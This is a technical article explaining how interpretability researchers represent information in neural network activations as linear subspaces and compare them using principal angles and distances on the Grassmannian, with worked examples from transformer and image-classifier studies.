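# Subspaces of neural representations and how to compare them on the Grassmannian

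## Neurons, directions and subspaces

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The network computes long lists of numbers, and much of the research tries to find out what those numbers represent, for example whether and where a language model keeps track of the subject of a sentence. Some researchers examine the numbers one at a time. Many now describe a piece of information by a *linear subspace*, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat through the origin of the space of all possible lists. When two groups look for the same information, or one group looks twice, they get two subspaces and need to know whether they have found the same thing. Linear algebra can compare the subspaces exactly, but deciding what a match or a mismatch means is harder because the estimates shift when the data, the analysis or the network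 changes.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is an *activation*, and each of its coordinates is a *neuron*. For example, with d = 3, the activation (9, 0, 0) has a value of 9 for its first neuron and 0 for the other two.

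Both parts of a layer add something to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation of layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The activation after layer ℓ equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is the *residual stream*. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention module, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily add their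 results in separate subspaces without interfering. *Talking Heads*, a study of how earlier layers pass information to later ones in two language models, found such subspaces carrying information between layers, including one with just three dimensions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Whether neurons are a natural unit depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a special role. The residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would give a model with the same behaviour but entirely different neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out.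 The looser usage, in which any coordinate counts, is more convenient when the same method is applied to both kinds of space.

The rotation argument shows that residual-stream neurons need not mean anything, but in trained models they are apparently not quite meaningless. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. The paper provisionally traces this effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately.

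### One plane, two bases

A *direction* is a line through the origin of activation space, specified by a unit vector u. The dot product of u with an activation h measures how far h extends along that line. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a direction can represent a concept, and the dot product approximates how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

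Some information is represented along more than one direction. The *span* of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors that can be made by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results, and it is always a subspace. A *basis* is a set of vectors that spans the subspace but would no longer span it if any vector were removed. The number of vectors in the basis is the subspace's dimension, k. If the basis vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the basis is *orthonormal*.

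Take d = 3 and the two vectors

$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,1,\,2), \qquad a_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,\,2,\,-2).$$

Both have length 1 and their dot product is zero, so they form an orthonormal basis of a plane. Now take

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\,1,\,0), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3\sqrt{2}}(1,\,-1,\,4).$$

Since b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, both vectors lie in the plane of a₁ and a₂ and form another orthonormal basis of it, even though they look unrelated to the first pair.

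The *projection* of an activation onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to it. Given an orthonormal basis, the projection is the sum of the basis vectors, each multiplied by its dot product with the activation. For h = (9, 0, 0), the first basis gives the coordinates 6 and 3, so the projection is 6a₁ + 3a₂ = (5, 4, 2). The second basis gives the coordinates 6.36 and 2.12, approximately, and the same projection. The remainder of h, (4, −4, −2), is perpendicular to the plane.

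This works for any subspace. Put the k orthonormal basis vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ, the *projector*, then sends every activation to its projection. Any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace has the form UR, where R is a k × k orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and R drops out:

$$(UR)(UR)^\top = U R R^\top U^\top = U U^\top = P.$$

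Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil (2020), in *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook*, accordingly identify a subspace either with the whole family of its bases or with its single projector. For the example plane, both pairs of vectors yield

$$P = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 & 2 \\ 4 & 5 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that a program returns a₁ and a₂ on its first run and b₁ and b₂ on its second. Both pairs span the same subspace, so their projectors are identical. Ignoring sign, each b is at 45 degrees to each a, a cosine of about 0.71. A researcher who compares the runs vector by vector and requires a cosine of 0.9 for a match will find no matches, and may well conclude that the method is unreliable even though the subspace has not changed.

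In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied directions that one training run of an interpretability tool finds and the next does not. They found that these directions concentrate in subspaces that do recur across runs. They interpret much of the instability as "basis ambiguity", meaning that different runs can find different bases for the same subspace. Some of those bases can still be more informative than others. If one vector in a plane responds to a single concept and its neighbours respond to mixtures, the projector onto the plane does not record that difference.

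The *Grassmannian* is the space whose points are the k-dimensional subspaces of d-dimensional space, so both bases of the example plane correspond to the same point. The distance between two points is calculated from the *principal angles*, which describe how far the two subspaces tilt away from each other.

### From activations to a subspace

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. A researcher collects n activations h₁, …, hₙ, computes their mean μ, and forms the d × d covariance matrix

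$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top.$$

For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the variance of the activations along u. The eigenvectors of C are the vectors v that C only rescales, so that Cv = λv, and for a unit eigenvector the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is the PCA subspace. When Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to the initial token vectors of transformers with large d, the eigenvalues fell off quickly, a sign that these vectors occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. The basis can be ambiguous here too. If activations vary equally in all directions of the example plane and hardly at all perpendicular to it, the two largest eigenvalues tie, and a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂ are equally correct choices of eigenvectors. Real data rarely produce exact ties, but with a near-tie, a few new prompts can rotate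 the eigenvectors a lot within the plane while barely changing the plane itself. High variance also doesn't imply relevance. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output.

With labelled examples, a researcher can look for the directions that correspond to a chosen concept. The simplest method averages the activations for each class and subtracts one average from the other. *SLAM* (2026), a method for marking a language model's activations, builds its directions on such differences between contrasting sets of text. Two classes give one direction, and c classes give a subspace of at most c − 1 dimensions. Another method trains several *linear probes*, classifiers that predict the label from a weighted sum of the neurons, and takes the span of their weight vectors. The two methods can give different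 subspaces even on the same data, because a mean difference records how the classes differ on average, whereas a probe may give less weight to neurons that are noisy within each class.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder matrix D, which tries to rebuild h as Dz. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

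$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, weighted by λ. It pushes most entries to zero, so that each activation is reconstructed as a combination of a few columns of D. Each column is a direction, and researchers usually fix its length at 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z sparser. The columns together form the *dictionary*, which typically contains several times more than d directions because researchers assume *superposition*, meaning that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

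To get a subspace from an SAE, a researcher selects some of these directions and takes their span, whose dimension can be much smaller than the number of directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives an example from a toy network whose true features were known in advance. The network had to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, each group's 20 directions spanned only 5 dimensions, and the two subspaces were perpendicular. In a real model the groups aren't known in advance, so the selection depends on the researcher's judgement or on a further algorithm.

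A subspace can also be found by training on the network's output. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a rotation of activation space such that exchanging the first k rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. This objective depends only on the subspace, because rotating the k basis vectors among themselves leaves the exchange unchanged. Huang and Hahn also learn a rotation, but they use no hypothesis or outputs and instead train it so that each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. They then used mechanisms that earlier work had mapped in GPT-2 Small to score how far the effect of exchanging a piece of information concentrates in a single subspace (higher means more concentrated). With subspaces of the same sizes, their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.38 and 0.32 for two ways of dividing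 up the PCA eigenvectors and 0.21 for a random rotation. The criterion used to find a subspace clearly makes a difference, and two methods may disagree only because their criteria differ.

### What can change between two estimates

Even with the same method, a second estimate rarely matches the first exactly. Three things may have changed between the two estimates, and each raises a different question.

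A researcher can change the sample of inputs, such as prompts, while keeping the network and the method fixed. If the new text is of the same kind as the old, any change in the subspace is sampling error, and more data should reduce it. If the researcher moves from film reviews to news reports, a changed subspace may be a correct finding, because the network may represent the concept differently in the two settings, and more film reviews would not reveal that difference.

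The *analysis seed* is the random seed of the method that extracts the subspace. For an SAE or DAS, it sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, but it doesn't change the network or its activations. Standard PCA has no analysis seed, since the same activations always give the same covariance matrix. Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and found that one large SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of its features across runs. Since the network was the same in every run, this suggests that the method's training can reach several different solutions. It doesn't show whether those solutions span the same subspaces.

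The *network seed* is the random seed used to train the network itself. Changing it produces a new network with new activations, which lets a researcher test whether training leads to the same representation twice. Two networks may both have d = 4,096, but the fifth neuron of one has no particular connection to the fifth neuron of the other. By the rotation argument, even two models with identical behaviour can have differently oriented residual streams. A researcher therefore has to align the two spaces first, or compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. A mismatch also means something different here, because a subspace can be real in one network, and important to its computation, without having a counterpart in another. Barez and colleagues find better support for the claim that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms than for the stronger claim that their internal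 representations converge.

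## Arguments and experiments for subspaces over single neurons

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each item, and each neuron helps represent many items. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, so a researcher can read the code one neuron at a time. Reading a distributed code requires looking at combinations of neurons. Two early experiments tested which kind of code trained image classifiers use, and got opposite results.

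### Random directions and rotated neurons

A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried this with both single neurons and random directions. For neuron i, they picked the images x with the largest dot product φ(x)·eᵢ, where φ(x) is the activation vector for x and eᵢ is the unit vector along neuron i. For a random direction, they replaced eᵢ with a random vector v. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results for photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier. They concluded that the semantic information in the high layers belongs to the space as a whole and not to its individual neurons.

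The comparison relies on judging short rows of images by eye, and the similarity within a row could have a more ordinary explanation. If a network maps similar images to nearby activations, the images that lie furthest along any direction will tend to lie near each other and so look alike. Coherent rows would then show that activation space is well organised, but not that a random direction represents anything.

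Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images with pixels labelled for more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wood or the colour red. A neuron in a convolutional network produces a map over the image. They kept the top 0.5% of the neuron's values and compared the highlighted region with the labelled region for each concept. If the intersection of the two regions divided by their union exceeded 0.04, the neuron counted as a detector for that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, but they report that the ranking of networks is the same at other thresholds.

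They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and found 80% fewer distinct detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. A later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the rotation on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects, and the score dropped significantly in both. These rotations lose no information, since the next layer could undo them and compute the same output.

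Neurons in this layer therefore match human concepts better than random directions do. This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim, but weaker evidence against subspaces in general. Random directions don't show how well a direction fitted to a concept would match it, and a score that matches one neuron to one concept will miss any concept spread over several neurons. Bau and colleagues note that concepts often align with combinations of neurons.

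### Where neurons have a special status

Both groups studied AlexNet, so their disagreement probably comes from the measurements and not from the networks. The architecture explains why neurons can do better than random directions. ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). If (3, −2) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (3.54, 0.71). Both coordinates are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (3, −2). Because ReLU gives different results in different bases, training can exploit the basis in which it acts. For example, if a concept has its own neuron, the network can set weak evidence for that concept to zero without affecting the others. A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is a *privileged basis*.

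The residual stream of a transformer has no built-in basis of this kind, and neither do many word embeddings. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean much. Huang and Hahn tested this more directly in GPT-2 Small, using a measure of how concentrated a piece of information is. If the original neurons formed a privileged basis, blocks of them should have done better on this measure than blocks taken after a random rotation, but both averaged 0.21.

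The result doesn't hold everywhere. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent language model, the same researchers found that simply dividing up the original coordinates yields many nearly independent subspaces, and they call that basis "quite special". This fits the earlier finding that training with Adam can favour particular coordinates even where the architecture doesn't. Researchers therefore have to check whether neurons are good units for each network and each part of it.

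### Superposition

Even in layers with a privileged basis, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as one of the main reasons to prefer directions over single neurons. One explanation is that the network spreads each feature over many neurons, as the motor cortex seems to do. A suitable rotation could still give each feature its own axis if there were no more features than dimensions, but under superposition there are more features than dimensions.

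Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Give the features unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The network stores feature strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the single vector h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. It reads feature i back as ReLU(wᵢ·h). This is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without its bias term.

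| Strengths (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Stored vector h | Dot products wᵢ·h | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that is active alone comes back perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. Two equally strong features come back at half strength, and a weak feature next to a strong one disappears. When all three are active, they cancel. The scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent, as the condition for superposition. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be more fundamental. For example, the previous token can't be both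 "the" and another token, so features for different previous tokens can safely share a small space.

In the example, each feature has a one-dimensional subspace, but the three lines are not mutually orthogonal. If a researcher deletes feature 1 by removing everything along w₁, the stored vector for feature 2 also shrinks, from w₂ to (0, 0.87), and its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. The only subspace that cleanly separates these features from the rest of the network is the whole plane, which contains all three.

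This suggests that features overlap inside a subspace while different subspaces stay perpendicular. Huang and Hahn's toy network with two groups of mutually exclusive features showed this pattern, but their further experiments show that it depends on the data and the number of dimensions. With four groups (of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features), 12 dimensions were enough for perpendicular subspaces, and the network left about 7% of the variance unexplained. With 10 dimensions, it superposed the two larger groups, whose individual features occur less often, and left 17% unexplained. In another experiment, each of two groups was inactive 75% of the time, so features from different groups were rarely active together, and their directions were no longer fully perpendicular. A real network may well contain both perpendicular and overlapping subspaces.

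### Concepts that need several dimensions

Superposition packs many features into a few dimensions. Some single concepts also need more than one dimension, because of the relations between their values. On a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends although they are neighbours in the week. A circle avoids this. If day j (from 0 to 6) has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right),$$

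every pair of consecutive days is equally far apart, and adding three days is a rotation by 3/7 of a full turn. The circle lies in a plane, so the concept has a two-dimensional subspace. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported circles of this kind for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). As Huang and Hahn describe the search, it sorts SAE directions into clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilds activations from one cluster at a time, and uses PCA to find planes in which the shape is visible.

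In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to work out how many characters have passed since the last line break, compare that count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits. The researchers reformatted prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's activations.

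A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A weighted sum can also track a count that follows a curved path, so this accuracy doesn't establish that the count is represented along a single direction. The researchers therefore averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. The number six depends partly on the choice of data and cut-off. Averaging removes the variation between texts with the same count, and when the researchers instead trained a separate probe for each count, six components captured only 82% of the variance of the probes' weights.

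Two interventions support the claim that the model uses this subspace. Removing the leading components at an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with removing random subspaces of equal dimension. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They caution that a subspace spanned by one group of features may also hold other features in superposition. They consider this less of a problem here because the count is active on most tokens, which leaves little room for sharing.

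If the model represented 150 counts along a single ray, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1 to keep the counts distinguishable, and the model's normalisation steps would remove much of that difference in length. A curve in several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths.

The extra dimensions also make comparison easier. Suppose that the current count i and the line width k lie on circles at angles iθ and kθ. If an attention head rotates one circle by an offset εθ, the dot product between the two becomes

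$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big),$$

which reaches its maximum when exactly ε characters remain. In one dimension the product of i and k would just keep growing with i, with no peak near the end of the line. The curves in Claude are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align them at an offset in this way. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the number of characters remaining. That estimate has a smaller range than the count itself, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

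In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. No single neuron or direction would have revealed this arrangement. On real text, the boundary ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

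### Finding subspaces without a chosen concept

The researchers in the counting study knew which variable they were looking for. Huang and Hahn (ICLR 2026) wanted to divide the whole activation space without naming any variable first. Their method, *neighbor distance minimization* (NDM), assumes that each activation combines one value from each of several groups. Projecting onto the correct subspace for one group removes the other groups' values, so many activations coincide or nearly coincide, whereas a subspace that mixes groups leaves them scattered.

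The method learns an orthogonal matrix R, which turns each activation hₙ into ĥₙ = Rhₙ. It then cuts the d coordinates of ĥₙ into S blocks, and each block is one subspace. Writing the part of ĥₙ in block s with a superscript, the objective is

$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m \neq n} \left\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_m^{(s)} \right\rVert_2 \qquad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I.$$

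For every activation and every block, the training procedure finds the nearest other activation within that block and adjusts R to bring the two closer. The constraint prevents R from doing so by shrinking the space.

Two independent yes-or-no facts stored along the two axes of a plane give four possible activations, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). With one block per axis, each activation shares its value in each block with another activation, so the objective is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first coordinates to 0, −0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the second to 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. Half of the nearest-neighbour distances are now 0.71, and the objective rises to 0.71. Minimising it therefore favours the axes that store the two facts separately.

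Nearest-neighbour distances also give a rough estimate of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. Rotating the space leaves its total entropy unchanged, so if the entropies of the separate blocks fall, the blocks must share less information. NDM therefore approximately searches for the most independent subspaces. The link is heuristic because the standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distances, while NDM uses the distances themselves.

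The objective doesn't determine the block sizes, so the algorithm starts with many small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs, or how much one block reveals about the other. It merges pairs above a threshold and keeps training until none remain. In the toy network with two groups, this produced two blocks of six dimensions, each containing one of the true groups. Each block has one more dimension than its group needs because the blocks must fill the entire space. On larger toy networks, the method came close to the true partition but sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed groups. To reduce this problem in the toy tests, Huang and Hahn had to re-randomise pairs of poor blocks during training.

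They then applied NDM to GPT-2 Small. To interpret a subspace, they took an activation, projected it onto the subspace, and searched about 1.2 million other activations for projections in a similar direction. They read the corresponding texts and looked for what these had in common. After layer 4 the method divided the 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces:

| Interpretation | Number of subspaces | Dimensions |
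|---|---|---|
| The current token and its immediate context | 5 | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 |
| Repetition of the current token | 1 | 64 |
| The previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 32, 32 |

Interpretations based on reading examples can be too generous, so Huang and Hahn also ran an independent check on GPT-2. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They then replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence that listed the names in the opposite order. At the tokens just after the names, where the task requires information about the previous token, replacing the previous-token subspace reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 3.60 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The next largest effect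 of any subspace was 0.03, so in this case the intervention supports the interpretation.

After layer 9 there were 13 subspaces, four of which had no clear interpretation. In one of the unclear subspaces after layer 4, nearly all activations point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length. The length is small in the middle of words that span several tokens, and around 2,000 at the end-of-text marker. A subspace can evidently affect the output even when its content is unclear. After layer 8, a subspace with the same pattern had the largest effect on the model's answer in a test about the position of the subject (2.31, compared with 0.78 for the next largest).

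Huang and Hahn gave larger models prompts that contradict facts the models had memorised. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for his field. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, altering a 256-dimensional subspace affected the use of memorised facts but not copying from the prompt, while a 64-dimensional subspace was important for copying. The method found similar separations in Gemma-2-2B. The result shows separate routes to the output, but it doesn't establish exactly what each subspace encodes because the mechanisms behind these answers are largely unknown.

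The average score of 0.71 on GPT-2 needs some discounting, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests that they report. The other settings scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The 0.71 is still higher than the 0.56 from the best of several ways to build subspaces out of clustered SAE directions, which went through a similar selection. With the same settings but activations from OpenWebText instead of the more varied MiniPile, the average fell to 0.61. NDM also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular. In GPT-2 it started with blocks of 32 dimensions, so a two-dimensional circle of weekdays would have to share its block with at least 30 other dimensions.

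### Curved sets inside subspaces

Even the right subspace can leave out most of what is interesting about a concept. The character count varies along a single curve in a six-dimensional subspace, and most points in that subspace are far from the curve. For example, the point halfway between the average representations for 20 and 120 characters is in the subspace but may not represent 70 characters or any other count.

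Two different codes can even have the same subspace. Suppose one code arranges the days of the week around a circle in their usual order, so that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. A second code uses the same circle but puts each day three positions after the previous one. Monday then lies between Wednesday and Saturday, and a small rotation no longer moves from one day to the next. Both codes have the same plane and projector, so any distance between their subspaces is zero. To notice the difference, a researcher has to compare where the individual days lie within the plane.

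Dictionaries of directions have the opposite problem, because they can break one curve into many pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for character count, learned by a relative of the SAE. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and interpolating between the two or three active at a time rebuilt the curve quite closely. Someone looking only at the list of features would see ten overlapping detectors and miss the curve. Neighbouring features point in similar directions, more distant ones in partly opposite directions, and still more distant ones in somewhat similar directions again. The researchers obtained the same pattern by projecting an idealised set of 150 vectors down to five dimensions, so it is a natural result of fitting a strongly curved path into a small subspace.

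Some researchers would go further and replace global subspaces as the basic unit. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activation space as a collection of local regions, citing earlier evidence that a word's activations form separate regions for its different uses. It argues that existing subspace methods either depend on a chosen concept or task, or lack a shared, scalable model of local geometry. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* raises a related problem. Scaling up an activation leaves its direction unchanged but can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction may have different effects at different strengths. A linear subspace contains every multiple of each of its vectors, so it can't show where such a change occurs.

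The subspace is still useful despite these objections. In the counting study, it was the natural object to intervene on, while the researchers used the curve to explain how attention heads build and compare the counts. But they could draw the curve only because they knew the count at every token and could average the activations for each value. They expect this kind of analysis to be much harder for concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

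## How the distance between two subspaces is measured

Extracting a subspace twice gives two matrices of basis vectors. The distance between the subspaces must not depend on which bases the program returned. Camille Jordan described the angles between subspaces in 1875, and computing a distance from them takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide whether a distance of 6.1 is large or an overlap of 0.05 is small.

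### The Grassmannian

Each point of the Grassmannian, written Gr(k, d), is one k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space. Gr(1, 3), for example, contains every line through the origin of ordinary space, and two numbers, such as a latitude and a longitude, pick out one of these lines. In general it takes k(d − k) numbers, which a count confirms. A matrix U with k columns of length d has dk entries. The columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which imposes k(k + 1)/2 equations. Rotating the columns within the subspace changes U but not the subspace, and such a rotation takes k(k − 1)/2 numbers to describe. Subtracting both leaves

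$$dk - \frac{k(k+1)}{2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} = k(d-k).$$

A 16-dimensional subspace of a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions therefore has 65,280 degrees of freedom.

Bendokat and colleagues state that the projectors P = UUᵀ of these subspaces are exactly the d × d matrices of rank k that satisfy Pᵀ = P and P² = P. The condition P² = P means that projecting a second time changes nothing, and Pᵀ = P makes the projection perpendicular. The diagonal entries of P add up to k (this sum is the *trace*, written tr). Comparing two projectors entry by entry would involve nearly 17 million entries for d = 4,096, but k angles are enough to describe how the subspaces lie relative to each other.

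### Principal angles

Two lines form one angle, and two k-dimensional subspaces form k angles, called *principal angles*. The smallest, θ₁, is the angle between the unit vectors p₁ in one subspace and q₁ in the other that have the largest possible dot product. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. The pairs pᵢ, qᵢ are called *principal vectors*. No principal angle exceeds 90 degrees, because a subspace that contains q also contains −q.

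A *singular value decomposition* (SVD) does the whole search at once. Let U and V be d × k matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ux, and every unit vector in the second has the form Vy, where x and y are unit vectors of length k. Their dot product is

$$(Ux)^\top (Vy) = x^\top (U^\top V)\, y.$$

UᵀV is the k × k table of dot products between the two bases. The SVD writes it as AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ ≥ 0. The largest possible value of xᵀ(UᵀV)y is σ₁, which occurs when x and y are the first columns of A and B. Among vectors perpendicular to these, the largest value is σ₂, and so on. Hence

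$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i, \qquad p_i = i\text{-th column of } UA, \qquad q_i = i\text{-th column of } VB.$$

Changing the bases replaces U by UR and V by VS, where R and S are orthogonal k × k matrices. The table of dot products becomes

$$(UR)^\top (VS) = R^\top A \Sigma B^\top S = (R^\top A)\,\Sigma\,(S^\top B)^\top .$$

RᵀA and SᵀB are again orthogonal, so (RᵀA)Σ(SᵀB)ᵀ is an SVD of the new table with the same Σ. The principal vectors also stay the same, though their coordinates in the two bases change. Rotating the entire activation space by a matrix Q also leaves Σ unchanged, since (QU)ᵀ(QV) = UᵀV.

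For an example in four dimensions, let one plane have the basis u₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), u₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) and the other the basis

$$v_1 = (\cos 30^\circ,\ 0,\ \sin 30^\circ,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (0,\ \cos 60^\circ,\ 0,\ \sin 60^\circ).$$

The table of dot products is diagonal, with entries 0.87 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 30 and 60 degrees. Now let the program return (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 for the second plane instead. The table becomes

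$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.61 \\ 0.35 & -0.35 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are still 0.87 and 0.5, so the principal angles are still about 30 and 60 degrees. No entry of the matrix is the cosine of either angle, and someone who compared only individual pairs of basis vectors would find a smallest angle of 52 degrees.

The number of principal angles equal to zero is the dimension of the intersection. The two planes in the example have no zero angle, so they meet only at the origin. This is impossible in three dimensions, where two planes always share at least a line.

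In *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, Ye and Lim (2014) derive from earlier work that if rotating the whole space leaves a distance between k-dimensional subspaces unchanged, then the distance is a function of the k principal angles. All such distances therefore differ only in how they combine these angles.

### Geodesic distance

The shortest path on the Grassmannian turns each pᵢ towards its partner qᵢ at a constant speed, with all of them arriving at the same time. Let rᵢ be the unit vector perpendicular to pᵢ for which qᵢ = cos θᵢ pᵢ + sin θᵢ rᵢ. The path is then

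$$\gamma(t) = \mathrm{span}\{\cos(t\theta_i)\,p_i + \sin(t\theta_i)\,r_i \;:\; i = 1,\dots,k\}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

In the example, the halfway point is a plane tilted by 15 degrees in one direction and 30 in the other. The separate turns take place in perpendicular planes, so their lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, and the *geodesic distance* is

$$d_g = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2},$$

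with the angles in radians. For 30 and 60 degrees (0.52 and 1.05 radians) it is 1.17. The distance is largest when every angle is 90 degrees, which gives (π/2)√k, or 2.22 for two planes. Two subspaces can be this far apart only if 2k is at most d, since otherwise they must intersect.

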